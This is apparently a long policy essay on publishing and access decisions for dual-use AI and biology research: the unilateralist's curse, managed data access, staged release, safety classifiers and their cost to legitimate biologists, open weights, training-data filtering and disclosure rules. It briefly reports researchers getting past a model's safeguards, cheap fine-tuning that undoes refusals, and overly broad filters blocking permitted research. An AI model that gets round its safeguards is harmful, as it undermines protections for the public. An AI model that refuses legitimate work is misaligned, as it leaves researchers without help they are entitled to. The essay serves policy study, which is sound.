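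$$2\,(1-0.9c)<1,\quad\text{or}\quad c>\frac{0.5}{0.9}\approx 56\%$$

An automatic software update can pass that mark in days, while a new type of lock might take decades. If no fix exists, $c$ stays at zero and publication helps only the attackers.

Misuse of AI often exploits people's habits instead of faulty code. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who faked a chief executive's voice on the telephone. The fraud relied on people recognising one another by voice, which no software patch can fix. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will do more harm than good to security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. They leave out the other benefits of publishing, so a paper that slightly harms security might still be well worth publishing.

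For weapons of mass destruction, the model supports being careful with technical details more than staying silent about risks. Shevlane and Dafoe use nuclear weapons as an example. A civil defence planner needs to know how large an explosion might be and how far the fallout could travel, but not how to build the bomb. Similarly, a hospital preparing for an epidemic can use a warning about the kind of disease to expect, even if the warning doesn't explain how to make it.

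Human-like AI also moves the lower edge of the Goldilocks zone, because an assistant that explains a technical paper lets more people apply it. So a decision to publish that was sound in 2005 might not be sound now. Developers can reduce this effect by training models to refuse, but an author can't count on every developer to do so.

Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers deciding whether to publish ask, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" They think researchers should ignore the argument, often made in the field, that withholding a paper is pointless because another group will soon publish the same thing. If every group reasons that way, they all publish, even when they would all have preferred that nobody did.

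### The unilateralist's curse

Even groups that consider whether to publish such findings will sometimes disagree. Bostrom and colleagues showed that when any one of several groups can act alone, the result is biased towards action, even if all of them are honest, competent and concerned only with the common good. They call this the unilateralist's curse.

Suppose that $N$ groups have independently made the same dangerous discovery, that it would be better for nobody to publish it, and that each group has a probability $p$ of wrongly deciding to publish. All of them stay silent with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the chance that at least one publishes is

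$$P=1-(1-p)^N$$

If ten groups each independently have a 5% chance of publishing a dangerous finding, the chance that at least one publishes it is $1-0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The outcome depends on the group that is most optimistic about publishing, just as the winner of an auction tends to be the bidder who most overestimated the prize.

Bostrom and colleagues derive $p$ from a simple model of error. Each group's estimate of the value of publishing differs from the true value by a random amount that follows a bell curve. If the true value is below zero by one standard deviation of that error, a single group mistakes publishing for beneficial about 16% of the time. With four groups, the chance that at least one makes the mistake is about 50%.

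The formula assumes that the groups err independently, which they rarely do. Scientists in one field read the same papers and attend the same conferences, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If their errors matched perfectly, the chance that at least one of ten groups publishes would fall from 40% to 5%, the same as for a single group. But the model also leaves out the desire for credit and the fear that a rival will publish first, both of which raise $p$ for every group.

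In the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, pieced the mechanism together and published it. They accepted that this might help other countries build the bomb, but thought secrecy had left nuclear policy to a small security elite. Bostrom and colleagues say it may be too soon to judge whether publishing was a mistake. Either way, one magazine acting on its own view of the public interest overrode the decisions of four governments.

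Groups can avoid the unilateralist's curse in several ways. They can share their evidence and reasoning, though when the information is hazardous, they may disagree about whether to share it at all. Each group can also demand a stronger case for publishing than it would if it were alone, because its decision only matters if all the others have chosen silence. In one version of the model, two groups should each wait until publishing looks better than neutral by about half a standard deviation, and four groups should wait until it looks better by one standard deviation.

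*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that the unilateralist's curse does not affect all agents, since rational ones would allow for it. This is right in theory but less reassuring in practice, because a scientist often does not know how many other laboratories have the same result.

The most practical remedy is for researchers to let a group decide and to follow its decision while remaining free to disagree. Suppose five laboratories in the model each have the 16% chance of error. If any of them can publish alone, the chance of a harmful publication is about 58%. If one laboratory, chosen by any arbitrary rule, decides for all five, the chance drops to 16%. If three of the five have to agree, it is about 3%. Shared review can protect against mistakes even if the reviewers' judgment is no better than the authors'.

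But the same arithmetic applies to vetoes. If any of a committee's ten members can block a paper, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly objecting, the committee will reject about 40% of harmless papers. Bostrom and colleagues treat this "spoiling" as the same problem in reverse. A review panel that votes avoids both errors better than one that requires unanimous approval.

Review by separate journals is also weaker than it looks, because an author refused by one can try another. Suppose each of four journals has a 30% chance of accepting a paper that all of them ought to refuse. An author who tries them in turn will succeed about 76% of the time. The journals therefore need a common standard. Park's *New standards for publication of sensitive research* reports that in February 2003, a group of 32 editors asked their peers to design procedures for handling such papers and to consider withholding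 data that could aid biological weapons. The editors also wanted papers to contain enough detail for others to check them, which conflicts with withholding data. Journals also cannot stop authors from posting papers online.

Some historical cases count against this idea. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, though most people with the same access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Much scientific progress also came from people whose contemporaries disapproved. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another online reply, makes a similar argument. Bostrom and colleagues answer that successes may be more memorable than failures. They also argue that past scholars were often too deferential and benefited from a push towards independence, which modern science no longer needs because it rewards originality.

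Their answer is speculative. A better reason to treat weapons differently is that a usable recipe for an epidemic can't be withdrawn once people have copied it, and the people it harms have no chance to reply. By contrast, Ellsberg's critics could argue with him afterwards, and scientists can refute a wrong theory.

### Proposals for AI papers

In 2021 the Partnership on AI, a consortium of technology companies, academics and civil society groups, made six recommendations, two each for individual researchers, research leaders, and conferences and journals. It asked researchers to report more about their work, including its likely consequences and how much computing power it took, and to make discussion of consequences a normal part of research. Reporting computing power is relevant to security because it indicates who could afford to repeat the work. The Partnership asked research leaders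 to review possible harms earlier and praise people who point them out. It asked conferences and journals to include consequences in peer review and to set up a separate process for papers that might be too risky to publish.

The most useful part of the scheme is that it splits review between two groups. Ordinary reviewers would judge only whether the authors had thought seriously about consequences. A different panel, with a wider range of expertise, would decide what to do about a dangerous paper, such as cutting parts of it or restricting the code to vetted people. If one group did both jobs, authors who described a risk candidly would give it a reason to reject their paper, so they would soon learn to describe risks vaguely.

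NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, began an experiment of this kind in 2020 by requiring authors to submit a statement of their work's broader impact. It also sent some papers to ethics advisers and rejected four of more than 9,000 submissions on ethical grounds. In 2021 it introduced a checklist that also covered reproducibility and research ethics. Impact statements take little effort to write, but they easily become generic, because everyone working on face recognition can copy the same paragraph about surveillance. The Partnership on AI therefore suggested that authors focus on what their own paper adds and cite existing discussions of the rest. Its examples were mostly about surveillance, bias and fake media, so the scheme would need experts in biology and chemistry before it could handle weapons.

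AI researchers seem fairly open to having their work reviewed before publication. *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reports an autumn 2019 survey of people who had published at two leading conferences. (The lead author is not the Zhang of the novice trial.) Of the 3,030 researchers contacted, 524 answered at least part of the survey. Of these, 59% agreed that institutions should review potentially harmful work before publication, with 20% agreeing strongly.

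That majority endorsed a mild form of review, which the question described as a strong norm or policy of having serious discussions about the ethics of publishing. The question didn't say that anyone could stop a paper, and support for a veto might have been much lower. The response rate was only 17%, and the survey predates ChatGPT by three years, so it is a poor guide to opinion today.

Among respondents, 84% said that researchers must always share a general description of their methods, but only 22% said the same of the trained model. Most thought that sharing code and training data should be encouraged but not required. Even in a field known for its openness, few researchers regarded complete disclosure as a duty. Withholding the most directly usable parts of a dangerous study would therefore not break a norm that most of them held.

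### Keeping the data but publishing the paper

The main obstacle in 2012 was that nobody could share sensitive details selectively. A paper in *Science* on 2 October 2025 shows one way to do this. Researchers led by Microsoft found that AI protein-design tools could produce versions of harmful proteins that DNA suppliers' screening software did not always recognise. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* explains how they handled the finding.

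The team began the project in late 2023 and kept it confidential for about two years. It followed the procedure for handling a "zero-day", a software flaw that attackers could exploit before anyone has fixed it. For ten months it worked with partners, including DNA suppliers and biosecurity organisations, to test the weakness and develop better screening. It published only after suppliers had widely adopted the improvements.

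The team also asked government agencies and biosecurity experts what the paper should contain. Some wanted everything published so that other researchers could reproduce the work, while others wanted restraint. As a compromise, the team published the paper but put the sensitive data and code under managed access. Researchers who want access apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, stating who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. A committee of experts reviews each request. The material is divided into tiers by hazard, and successful applicants sign agreements that include a duty of confidentiality. The rules also provide for declassifying material when the risk subsides and for another organisation to take over if IBBIS closes.

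Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed such a system. *Science* published a finding about a live security weakness without publishing the means to exploit it, and other scientists can still check the work. The arrangement also lets a body other than the authors decide who gets access, which is a recommended response to the unilateralist's curse. WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows* also emphasises that an outside organisation decides who has a legitimate reason to see the material.

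This case was unusually easy, although Microsoft offers the arrangement as a model for other fields. The weakness was in software run by a limited number of companies, which could update it. Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to borrowing from computer security hardly applies when the flaw is in a computer program. If a study found a new way for a virus to escape vaccines, there would be no patch to wait for, and delaying publication for two years could leave people no safer.

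Withheld test questions are a more routine example. Developers of tests for dangerous knowledge often keep many of the questions private, for two reasons. First, a question about a hazardous method can itself be informative, particularly next to the correct answer. Second, publication ruins the test, because a model trained on the answers will score well without having the ability being tested. Leaked questions had the same effect on people in the trial with novices. Secrecy therefore makes the score more accurate, which is rarely true of withheld data. The drawback is that outsiders can't tell whether the questions are any good. Managed access could reduce this problem by letting independent experts inspect a sample.

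Publishers have rules for obvious cases. Palgrave's *Editorial Policies*, for example, cover manuscripts with information that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health. This wording comes from the older debate about biological experiments. It fits a laboratory protocol well but is harder to apply to a large dataset in which no single entry is dangerous and which becomes useful to an attacker only after someone trains a model on it.

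Proposals from early 2026 are meant to fill that gap. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an article from the University of Virginia, discusses two: a policy paper in *Science* on governing biological data, and a framework by Sarah Carter and Greg Butchello of NTI, a security nonprofit, for access to biological AI tools. Both address who should get access and under what conditions, and the NTI framework would match the restrictions to the level of risk. Tiers make sense because most biological data are harmless and useful to medicine. If every dataset required an application, researchers would waste a lot of time, and reviewers would have less attention for the few dangerous ones.

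### Insiders, delays and advertising

Any system of restricted access favours insiders. A committee can easily recognise a professor at a famous university, but may hesitate over an equally honest researcher from a small laboratory in an unfamiliar country. This was a serious issue in the bird flu dispute, because countries that had supplied virus samples had a strong claim to see what others had learned from them. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy. The Partnership on AI admits that it is difficult to distinguish companies that withhold research for safety from those that are protecting valuable property.

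IBBIS's published procedure is a partial answer, since applicants know whom to ask and what to provide. It would be a better one if such bodies also reported how many requests they refuse and allowed appeals. Funding is another weak point. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently, which protects it from budget cuts but means that Microsoft both did the research and paid for the body that controls access to it. That is tolerable for one paper but would be a poor basis for a whole field, because most university laboratories couldn't afford to fund an endowment.

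Review also takes time. The Partnership on AI warned that slow panels would cause resentment in a fast-moving field, that peer reviewers were already overstretched, and that authors might lose credit for being first while they waited. Breit's committee dealt with the last problem in 1940 by recording the date of submission, and a modern panel could do the same. Delay does more damage when the finding is about current AI models, since several new generations may appear while a panel deliberates. The best way to save time is to review few papers. Hardly any AI research bears on weapons, and a discussion at the planning stage would deal with many of the exceptions before there were any results to withhold.

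Some evidence supports the objection that warnings advertise a danger. Ayman al-Zawahiri, who later led al-Qaeda, wrote in a 1999 memo that his side had become aware of chemical and biological weapons only because its enemies kept saying how easily people could make them. The programme that followed achieved very little, which suggests that drawing attackers' attention to a weapon doesn't by itself help them much. It would help them more if a capable AI assistant could do some of the remaining work. The Partnership on AI saw the same risk in its own proposals, since a thorough discussion of how criminals might misuse a paper could give them a "roadmap". It suggested that authors give reviewers the full discussion and publish a shorter one.

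Withholding research can also reveal information. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that papers on fission had vanished from Western journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to tell Stalin. Soviet spies were by then supplying much better evidence, so his letter probably wasn't decisive, but his conclusion was correct. Bostrom argues that clumsy suppression often backfires, because an adversary who sees someone hiding an idea will assume it is valuable. This is a reason to make restrictions routine. If journals regularly placed some data under managed access, an attacker would learn very little from a missing dataset. In the bird flu dispute, by contrast, the mere recommendation to redact two papers made headlines around the world.

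Better AI may also make findings harder to keep secret. In Shevlane and Dafoe's terms, withholding a finding achieves little if attackers can discover it themselves, and a model that can reason its way to new results makes independent discovery easier. This affects ideas more than data. A capable model might reconstruct an argument that an author left out, much as several physicists worked out the implications of fission within weeks of one another, but it can't so easily reconstruct a measurement that took two years in a laboratory. When authors must choose what to withhold, experimental data are usually the better candidate, at least until models can predict the results well enough to make the experiment unnecessary.

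## Who should get access to capable models?

The developer of an AI model can keep it for its own staff, sell access to approved customers or to anyone with an account, or let everybody download a copy. Each step toward wider access means more people could benefit, but it leaves the developer with less control over those who would do harm.

### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI started a public argument over who should get access to capable models in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and released only a version about a twelfth of that size. It feared that people would use the full model to write misleading news stories, impersonate others online and mass-produce abuse, spam and phishing messages, but it didn't list weapons among these uses. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, while outside researchers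 studied what people could do with it.

When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far", but its partners had found some grounds for concern. Readers in a Cornell survey gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, slightly above the 6.72 for a version half its size. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda.

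One can read this as proof that the fears were exaggerated, or as low-stakes practice for handling more dangerous models. The evidence for the first reading is thin, because OpenAI couldn't see what people did with copies on their own computers. The delay also didn't stop others from releasing similar models. In August 2019, two recent Brown University graduates published a replica of the full model, which they said had taken about $50,000 of computing.

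Staged release depends on harm showing up in the weaker versions, while there is still time to stop the release. That is plausible for spam, which is common and easy to notice. Staged release works badly for weapons of mass destruction, because attacks are so rare that nine months without one would reveal almost nothing about the risk. A developer worried about weapons has to rely on tests before release and on whatever control it keeps over the model afterwards.

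### From internal use to open weights

| Release | Who can use the model | What the developer can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | Its own staff | Everything, unless someone steals the weights |
| Vetted access | Approved organisations | Monitor use, change safeguards, withdraw access |
| Hosted service | Any customer | The same, but with far more users to watch |
| Open weights | Anyone | Very little once people have downloaded it |

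With a hosted service, the model stays on computers that the developer or a cloud company controls. Every question and answer passes through those computers, so the developer can block a request, investigate an account or repair a weakness for all users at once. With open weights, users run the model themselves. The developer can attach a licence but can't see who breaks it. The developer's main chance to limit misuse comes before release, when it decides what to train the model on and whether to release it.

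Keeping a model internal also carries some risk. The leading companies have models stronger than any they sell, and an employee or a thief might misuse one, though far fewer people have the opportunity.

### Safeguards and their cost to biologists

Developers protect hosted models in several layers. They train the model to decline dangerous requests. They also run separate, smaller AI systems, called classifiers or filters, that check users' requests and the model's answers and can block an answer the model would otherwise give. Finally, they monitor accounts for patterns that aren't visible in any single request. Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy* (2026), the company may warn suspected violators, limit their use or close their accounts. Some other companies have built filters similar to Anthropic's, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

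All of these layers make mistakes, and because hardly anyone is building a weapon, nearly all the people they stop are innocent. Suppose, to use invented figures, that one biology request in 100,000 belongs to a harmful project, and that a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Out of ten million requests, it would catch 95 harmful ones and flag about 200,000 harmless ones. If each request came from a different user, a developer that banned everyone flagged would ban about 2,100 innocent users for each dangerous one.

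The drawback of broad restrictions became obvious with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched in June 2026 with almost all biology requests blocked. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company knew this would frustrate legitimate users, but that building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months. The system passed blocked requests to a weaker Claude model, which answered instead. This makes a false alarm much less of a problem for someone with an everyday question, but not for a scientist who needs the stronger model.

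*Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reported at launch that all the safeguards together, including those for cybersecurity, triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. The rate for biologists could be much higher than this average over all users. If one session in 50 concerned biology and the filter stopped every one of them, the average would be only 2%, even though biologists could not use the model for their work at all.

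In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules that the filter learns from, with advice from internal and outside experts, and retrained it. In the company's tests, the new filter diverted about 85% fewer biology requests to the weaker model. People could now ask Fable about laboratory results, symptoms and school biology, and doctors could use it for more clinical work. The filter still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Anthropic conceded that Fable wasn't yet usable for professional research or drug development.

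The 85% figure counts diverted requests, so it measures how much the change helped honest users. Anthropic says it checked that the new filter still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests, but its announcement doesn't include the rate at which dangerous requests get through, so outsiders can't tell whether the change made misuse easier.

### One model under two names

Anthropic's answer for professional biologists is to sell the same model under two names. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, the first of its most capable class of models, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. On 9 June it released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to that group. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that less than three months before this release, the company had thought no existing safeguards were good enough for a public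 version.

The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, also differ only in their safeguards. Anthropic says anyone can use Fable, while organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The two perform almost equally on most work. On one test of scientific research tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes the gap to the tasks where Fable's safeguards were triggered.

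Users of Mythos accept closer supervision. By default, Anthropic keeps their conversations, and those of Fable users, for 30 days so that it can look for misuse. This is awkward for a drug company with trade secrets. Anthropic is introducing a system that stores the conversations on the customer's own computers and runs automated checks there. This would protect confidentiality better, but it might give Anthropic's investigators less information when they suspect misuse.

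Anthropic bases its case for vetting on the dual-use research it found on its service, particularly the two toxin projects that its filter let through. A filter has only the text of a conversation to go on, so if honest and dishonest researchers send the same requests, stopping 90% of the dishonest ones means stopping 90% of the honest ones too. Changing the filter's threshold affects both groups alike, so in Anthropic's words, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm". Distinguishing the two groups requires information from outside the conversation, such as who the researchers are and where they work.

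*Know Your Scientist*, a paper from February 2026, takes the same approach, borrowing from banking. Banks can't tell from a single transfer whether the money is going to a terrorist, so the law makes them check their customers' identities and watch how they behave afterwards. The paper argues that developers of biological AI should likewise ask whether they trust the user, because current systems can't reliably judge whether a particular output is dangerous.

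Anthropic's "cannot" is too strong for biology in general, because the company's August update shows that a better filter can distinguish a patient's question from a virologist's. The argument does hold for requests that honest and dishonest specialists both make, which are the ones professional biologists most need answered.

Vetting is good at keeping out the anonymous loner whom Amodei fears, who has no laboratory or employer to name, but it does much less to stop someone with excellent credentials. Bruce Ivins, the suspected anthrax attacker of 2001, worked in an American biodefence laboratory and would have passed almost any check of his identity and profession. A state weapons programme can also present respectable scientists, some of whom may not know what their work is for. That is why *Know Your Scientist* pairs identity checks with monitoring, and why Anthropic expects to keep using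 filters for the most dangerous requests.

Restricting access to a particular model also works only until other models catch up. On a protein-design test, Claude Opus 5.5 without safeguards scored 82.6%, while Mythos 5.1, which only vetted organisations could use, scored 79.1%. That supports Anthropic's decision to expand the biological safeguards on Opus 5.5. If cheaper models keep catching up, biologists who can't get vetted will be shut out of more and more of the product range.

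### Who gets in, and who decides

For several months, hardly any biologists had access to the strongest version. In late August, Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* announced that the company had enrolled the first participants in a programme for life scientists that it was setting up with the US government. Everyone else in biology and chemistry had to use the weaker Opus models. By November, Anthropic was taking applications through its Life Sciences Verification Program, which also offers more permissive safeguards on Opus and Sonnet models.

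OpenAI runs a similar scheme, the *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, for "select institutions" that already have service agreements with the company. It considers their biosafety and security controls, among other things, before granting access. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims.

Each of these conditions is reasonable, but together they favour large, rich institutions. A pharmaceutical company has a contract, a security department and a biosafety officer. A small university laboratory in a poor country may have none of these, even if it is doing excellent work on a disease that is spreading nearby. Price is a smaller obstacle, since Anthropic offers research projects up to $50,000 in credits. But in August, having those credits did not give a biologist access to Fable or Mythos for professional work.

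Banking offers a precedent for screening applicants, but it also shows how screening can exclude legitimate ones. In the 2010s, many banks responded to money-laundering rules by dropping money-transfer firms and small banks in poor countries, because checking them cost more than the business was worth. An AI company has the same incentive to turn away unfamiliar institutes, which take at least as much work to investigate as famous ones and will probably bring in less money. The company also suffers more from approving one bad applicant than from rejecting a hundred good ones, since few people will hear about most of those rejections.

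Nationality can limit access as much as money can. Anthropic doesn't offer its service in some countries, which shuts out their civilian scientists as well as their weapons programmes. In June 2026, soon after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, US government restrictions made both models unavailable. The technology news site DIGIT reported that the restrictions came after Amazon researchers got past Fable's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. On 26 June the government allowed a group of American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. Partners abroad were still waiting for access to it when Fable returned to general use.

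That episode involved hacking, not biology, but it shows that the US government has the final say over access to hosted American models. A hospital in Nairobi that built its research around one could lose it overnight, with no right of appeal. The ability to withdraw access is also the main safety advantage of a hosted model.

An independent body shared by developers could make access fairer, though scientists might still depend on others for it. IBBIS already decides who may see the withheld data from Microsoft's protein-design study. If it or a similar organisation vetted scientists once for all developers, a small laboratory would need only one application, and the reviewer would have no product to sell. Developers would need to trust its judgement, and governments might still overrule it.

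### Open weights and marginal risk

A laboratory anywhere can download a model with open weights without applying for access, adapt it to a local language or disease, and keep patients' data on its own machines. No foreign company or government can switch the model off. The largest models need expensive computers, but smaller versions run on modest equipment.

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani et al., 2024) describes broader benefits of open weights. Researchers can examine a model's inner workings and repeat one another's experiments, which they can't do reliably with a hosted model that the developer may change or retire. Start-ups can build products without depending on a larger competitor. Many people, rather than a few companies, can decide what a model should refuse. The same openness has drawbacks, because people can remove safeguards, nobody can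 monitor use, and the developer can't take the model back.

Kapoor and colleagues propose judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm they add to what people could already do with closed models and older technology such as search engines:

$$\Delta R = R(\text{with the open model})-R(\text{without it})$$

To estimate the difference, an analyst first specifies the threat, then assesses how large the risk already is and how well existing defences handle it. The analyst then looks for evidence that the open model increases the risk, asks how easily new defences could counter the increase, and states the assumptions behind the answer. Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to earlier studies of several kinds of misuse, including biological weapons, and found that most of the studies had skipped some of the steps. Studies of biological risk often showed that a model could supply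 dangerous information without showing that the model was any worse than the internet.

This demand is fair and follows the same reasoning as an uplift trial. But in 2024 the lack of evidence was partly due to a lack of experiments. Comparing each open model only with the previous one would also hide a gradual increase in risk. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline avoids this problem.

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, its staff made a version of the larger model as dangerous in biology as they could, on the assumption that somebody else would try. That version stayed below the company's High threshold and below its closed o3 model, and was at most slightly ahead of other open models. Testing the worst version is the right approach for open weights, because the developer can't rely on safeguards staying in place. But it assumes that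 outsiders won't later find a better method than the developer's staff did.

A developer who releases the weights of a dangerous model can't correct the mistake afterwards. Fable 5 was withdrawn within weeks of its launch, when officials had doubts about it, and came back later. Nobody could have withdrawn it if thousands of people had already copied the weights. So the same probability of danger should weigh more heavily against releasing weights than against opening a hosted service. Irreversibility matters when the possible harm is very large and waiting would reveal more about it. It isn't decisive by itself, since publishing a textbook is also irreversible.

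Closed models give some of that advance notice. In October 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. In late 2026, the strongest open models are Chinese and still some months behind. If a closed model turns out to be dangerous, governments and laboratories have roughly that long to prepare before anyone can download a comparable one. The lag is an average over general abilities, so it could be longer or shorter in biology.

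Vetting who can use Mythos protects people only until an open model can do the same work, unless the developers of open models hold something back as well. Anthropic made a similar point in its own defence in June, when it noted that other models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same software vulnerability that had led to the restrictions on Fable.

Closed models may also be helping open ones catch up. Anthropic says that seven Chinese laboratories have covertly collected Claude's answers to train their own models, a practice called distillation. It attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba alone, and several of the companies it names publish open weights. According to Anthropic, a model trained this way can gain dangerous biological abilities even if few of the answers concern biology, because it learns to reason better in general. Claude's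 safeguards don't carry over. Anthropic competes with these companies, so its claim about biology needs outside confirmation. If that claim is right, the filters that limit misuse by a hosted model's customers don't fully prevent other developers from copying its dangerous abilities.

### Leaving dangerous data out

A developer of an open model can try to keep it from learning the most dangerous material. Brixi, Durrant and colleagues did this in 2025 with Evo 2, a model trained on DNA from across the living world. They left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants. They then released the weights, the code and the training data.

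The exclusion preserved most of the model's value. Evo 2 could still predict, for example, which variants of the breast cancer gene BRCA1 are harmful. It performed poorly on the excluded viruses, as its makers intended, which made it less useful to virologists, who might have used it to study how those viruses evolve or to help design vaccines. Later research found that the protection is less durable than it first appears, because other people can work on an open model after its release. The viral genomes also remain in public databases, so another team could train a model on them.

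Leaving things out of a language model is harder, because dangerous knowledge is scattered through ordinary text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used automatic filters to remove documents related to biological threats, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on what remained. These models knew much less about the filtered subject than models trained on unfiltered text, and did about as well on unrelated subjects. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing needed for training. When the team tried to restore the missing knowledge, the models resisted more than ten times as long as models protected by earlier methods.

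That is the best evidence so far that a safeguard in an open model can last for some time. However, the models were small by current standards, and a larger model might infer some of what a small one could learn only from its training data. Filtering also limits a model's recall more than its reasoning, so the team recommends combining it with other protections.

Anthropic tried filtering in 2025 as well, with a more modest result. On a multiple-choice test of harmful knowledge, where guessing scores 25%, its filtered model scored 30.8% and an unfiltered one 33.7%. The company described this as a reduction of a third, measured from the level of guessing:

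$$\frac{33.7-30.8}{33.7-25}\approx 33\%$$

The model kept its useful abilities, but its score dropped by about three points on a test that both models nearly failed, which makes it hard to tell how much safer it is. A stricter filter would remove more dangerous text, but also more of the microbiology that students and doctors need.

The proposals from early 2026 for graded access to biological data would address the problem before developers start training. The policy paper in *Science* suggests five "Biosecurity Data Levels", modelled on the biosafety levels that determine how securely a laboratory must be built. Most data would stay at the lowest level, open to everyone. At higher levels, scientists would have to identify themselves, and for the most sensitive data they might have to work on a secure computer system instead of taking a copy. The NTI framework would grade access to finished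 biological AI tools in much the same way.

Grading the data has an advantage over Evo 2's approach because it would cover every developer who needs the data, including those who wouldn't leave it out voluntarily. It also keeps the data available to virologists, whom a blanket exclusion fails. But somebody has to decide each dataset's level, and countries would have to adopt similar rules, or researchers could deposit their data elsewhere. Countries that supply virus samples would also want access to the results, as they did in the bird flu dispute.

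Such a system can't withdraw sequences that are already public. It would be most useful for measurements that laboratories haven't made yet, especially those linking changes in a virus's genes to changes in what the virus does. A model can't easily learn those links from genomes alone. The measurements are also slow and expensive to produce, which makes them easier to track than text on the internet.

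## What must developers report, and what does the law require?

Anthropic and OpenAI decide for themselves which scientists may use their strongest models for biology, and developers choose most of their own tests and thresholds. Governments have started to regulate these decisions, mostly by requiring companies to disclose their practices. Few of the rules specify what those practices must be.

### Executive Order 14110

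The first federal attempt to set such requirements was the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which President Biden signed on 30 October. It defined a "dual-use foundation model" as a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of weights that performs very well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. Its first example of such a task was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts" to design, make, obtain or use CBRN weapons. The other two were powerful hacking and evading human control.

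The definition put the barrier-lowering argument into federal policy. It also covered models that someone could easily modify to become dangerous, and adding safeguards didn't exempt a model. Paul Scharre explained the clause about modification in a commentary for CNAS (2023). Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars, he wrote, but modifying one to undo its refusals might cost only a few hundred.

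Developers had to tell the Commerce Department about their training plans, who held the weights and how they protected them. They also had to share the results of safety tests, including any that examined whether the model made it easier for non-state groups to develop biological weapons. The duty to report depended on computing power because nobody knows what a model can do before training it. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations for most models and 10²³ for those trained mainly on biological sequences, which need far less computing to become useful. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report them too. A cluster at the reporting limit, running at its theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, would take about 12 days to reach the general threshold and 17 minutes to reach the biological one.

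The order required companies to share the results of tests they had run, but it did not set a level of danger at which they had to withhold a model. In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### Telling defenders first

A report to the government is useful only if somebody acts on it. In June 2024, while the order was still in force, a group of policy researchers who had interviewed 66 experts proposed a system called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. It would work as follows:

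1. Someone discovers that a model has a dangerous ability. The finder could be the developer, a hired evaluator, an independent researcher or a government tester.
2. The finder tells the developer and a coordinator, preferably an office in the US government.
3. The coordinator judges how serious the report is and passes it to the agency responsible for that kind of threat.
4. That agency checks the finding and brings together the people who can prepare a defence. For a biological threat, they might include health officials, other AI developers and DNA suppliers.
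5. The public learns about the ability later, after the defenders have had as much time as possible.

The proposal works only if attackers don't know about the ability or can't get access to a model that has it. A developer that finds the ability halfway through training can keep it secret and withhold the model. If the model's weights are already public, the proposal works only while attackers don't know about the ability, which may not be long.

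The researchers modelled the scheme loosely on the disclosure of software flaws, where the finder often gives the vendor 90 days to write a patch before publishing. The deadline stops the vendor from ignoring the flaw. A deadline makes less sense for an AI model's dangerous abilities, because no single company can remove the risk. A developer can restrict its own model, but competitors may reach the same ability within months, and defences such as a new vaccine or better-prepared hospitals could take years. But without any deadline, a company and a government could keep an embarrassing finding secret indefinitely.

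It is also harder to say what counts as a finding. A researcher can prove a software flaw exists by exploiting it, while Anthropic's experts had to judge whether Mythos 5.1 could replace a leading specialist. Many experts interviewed in 2024 complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. Vague definitions could lead cautious companies to send the coordinator many trivial reports and others to withhold serious ones.

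The United States has since adopted something similar for hacking. Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, orders agencies to create a clearinghouse for AI-related software vulnerabilities. It also asks developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine new models before sharing them with other trusted partners, though developers can decline. The Congressional Research Service, which describes the order in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), warns that a store of sensitive details about models and vulnerabilities could itself attract attackers. That would be an even greater worry with biological findings.

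### Binding rules in three states and Europe

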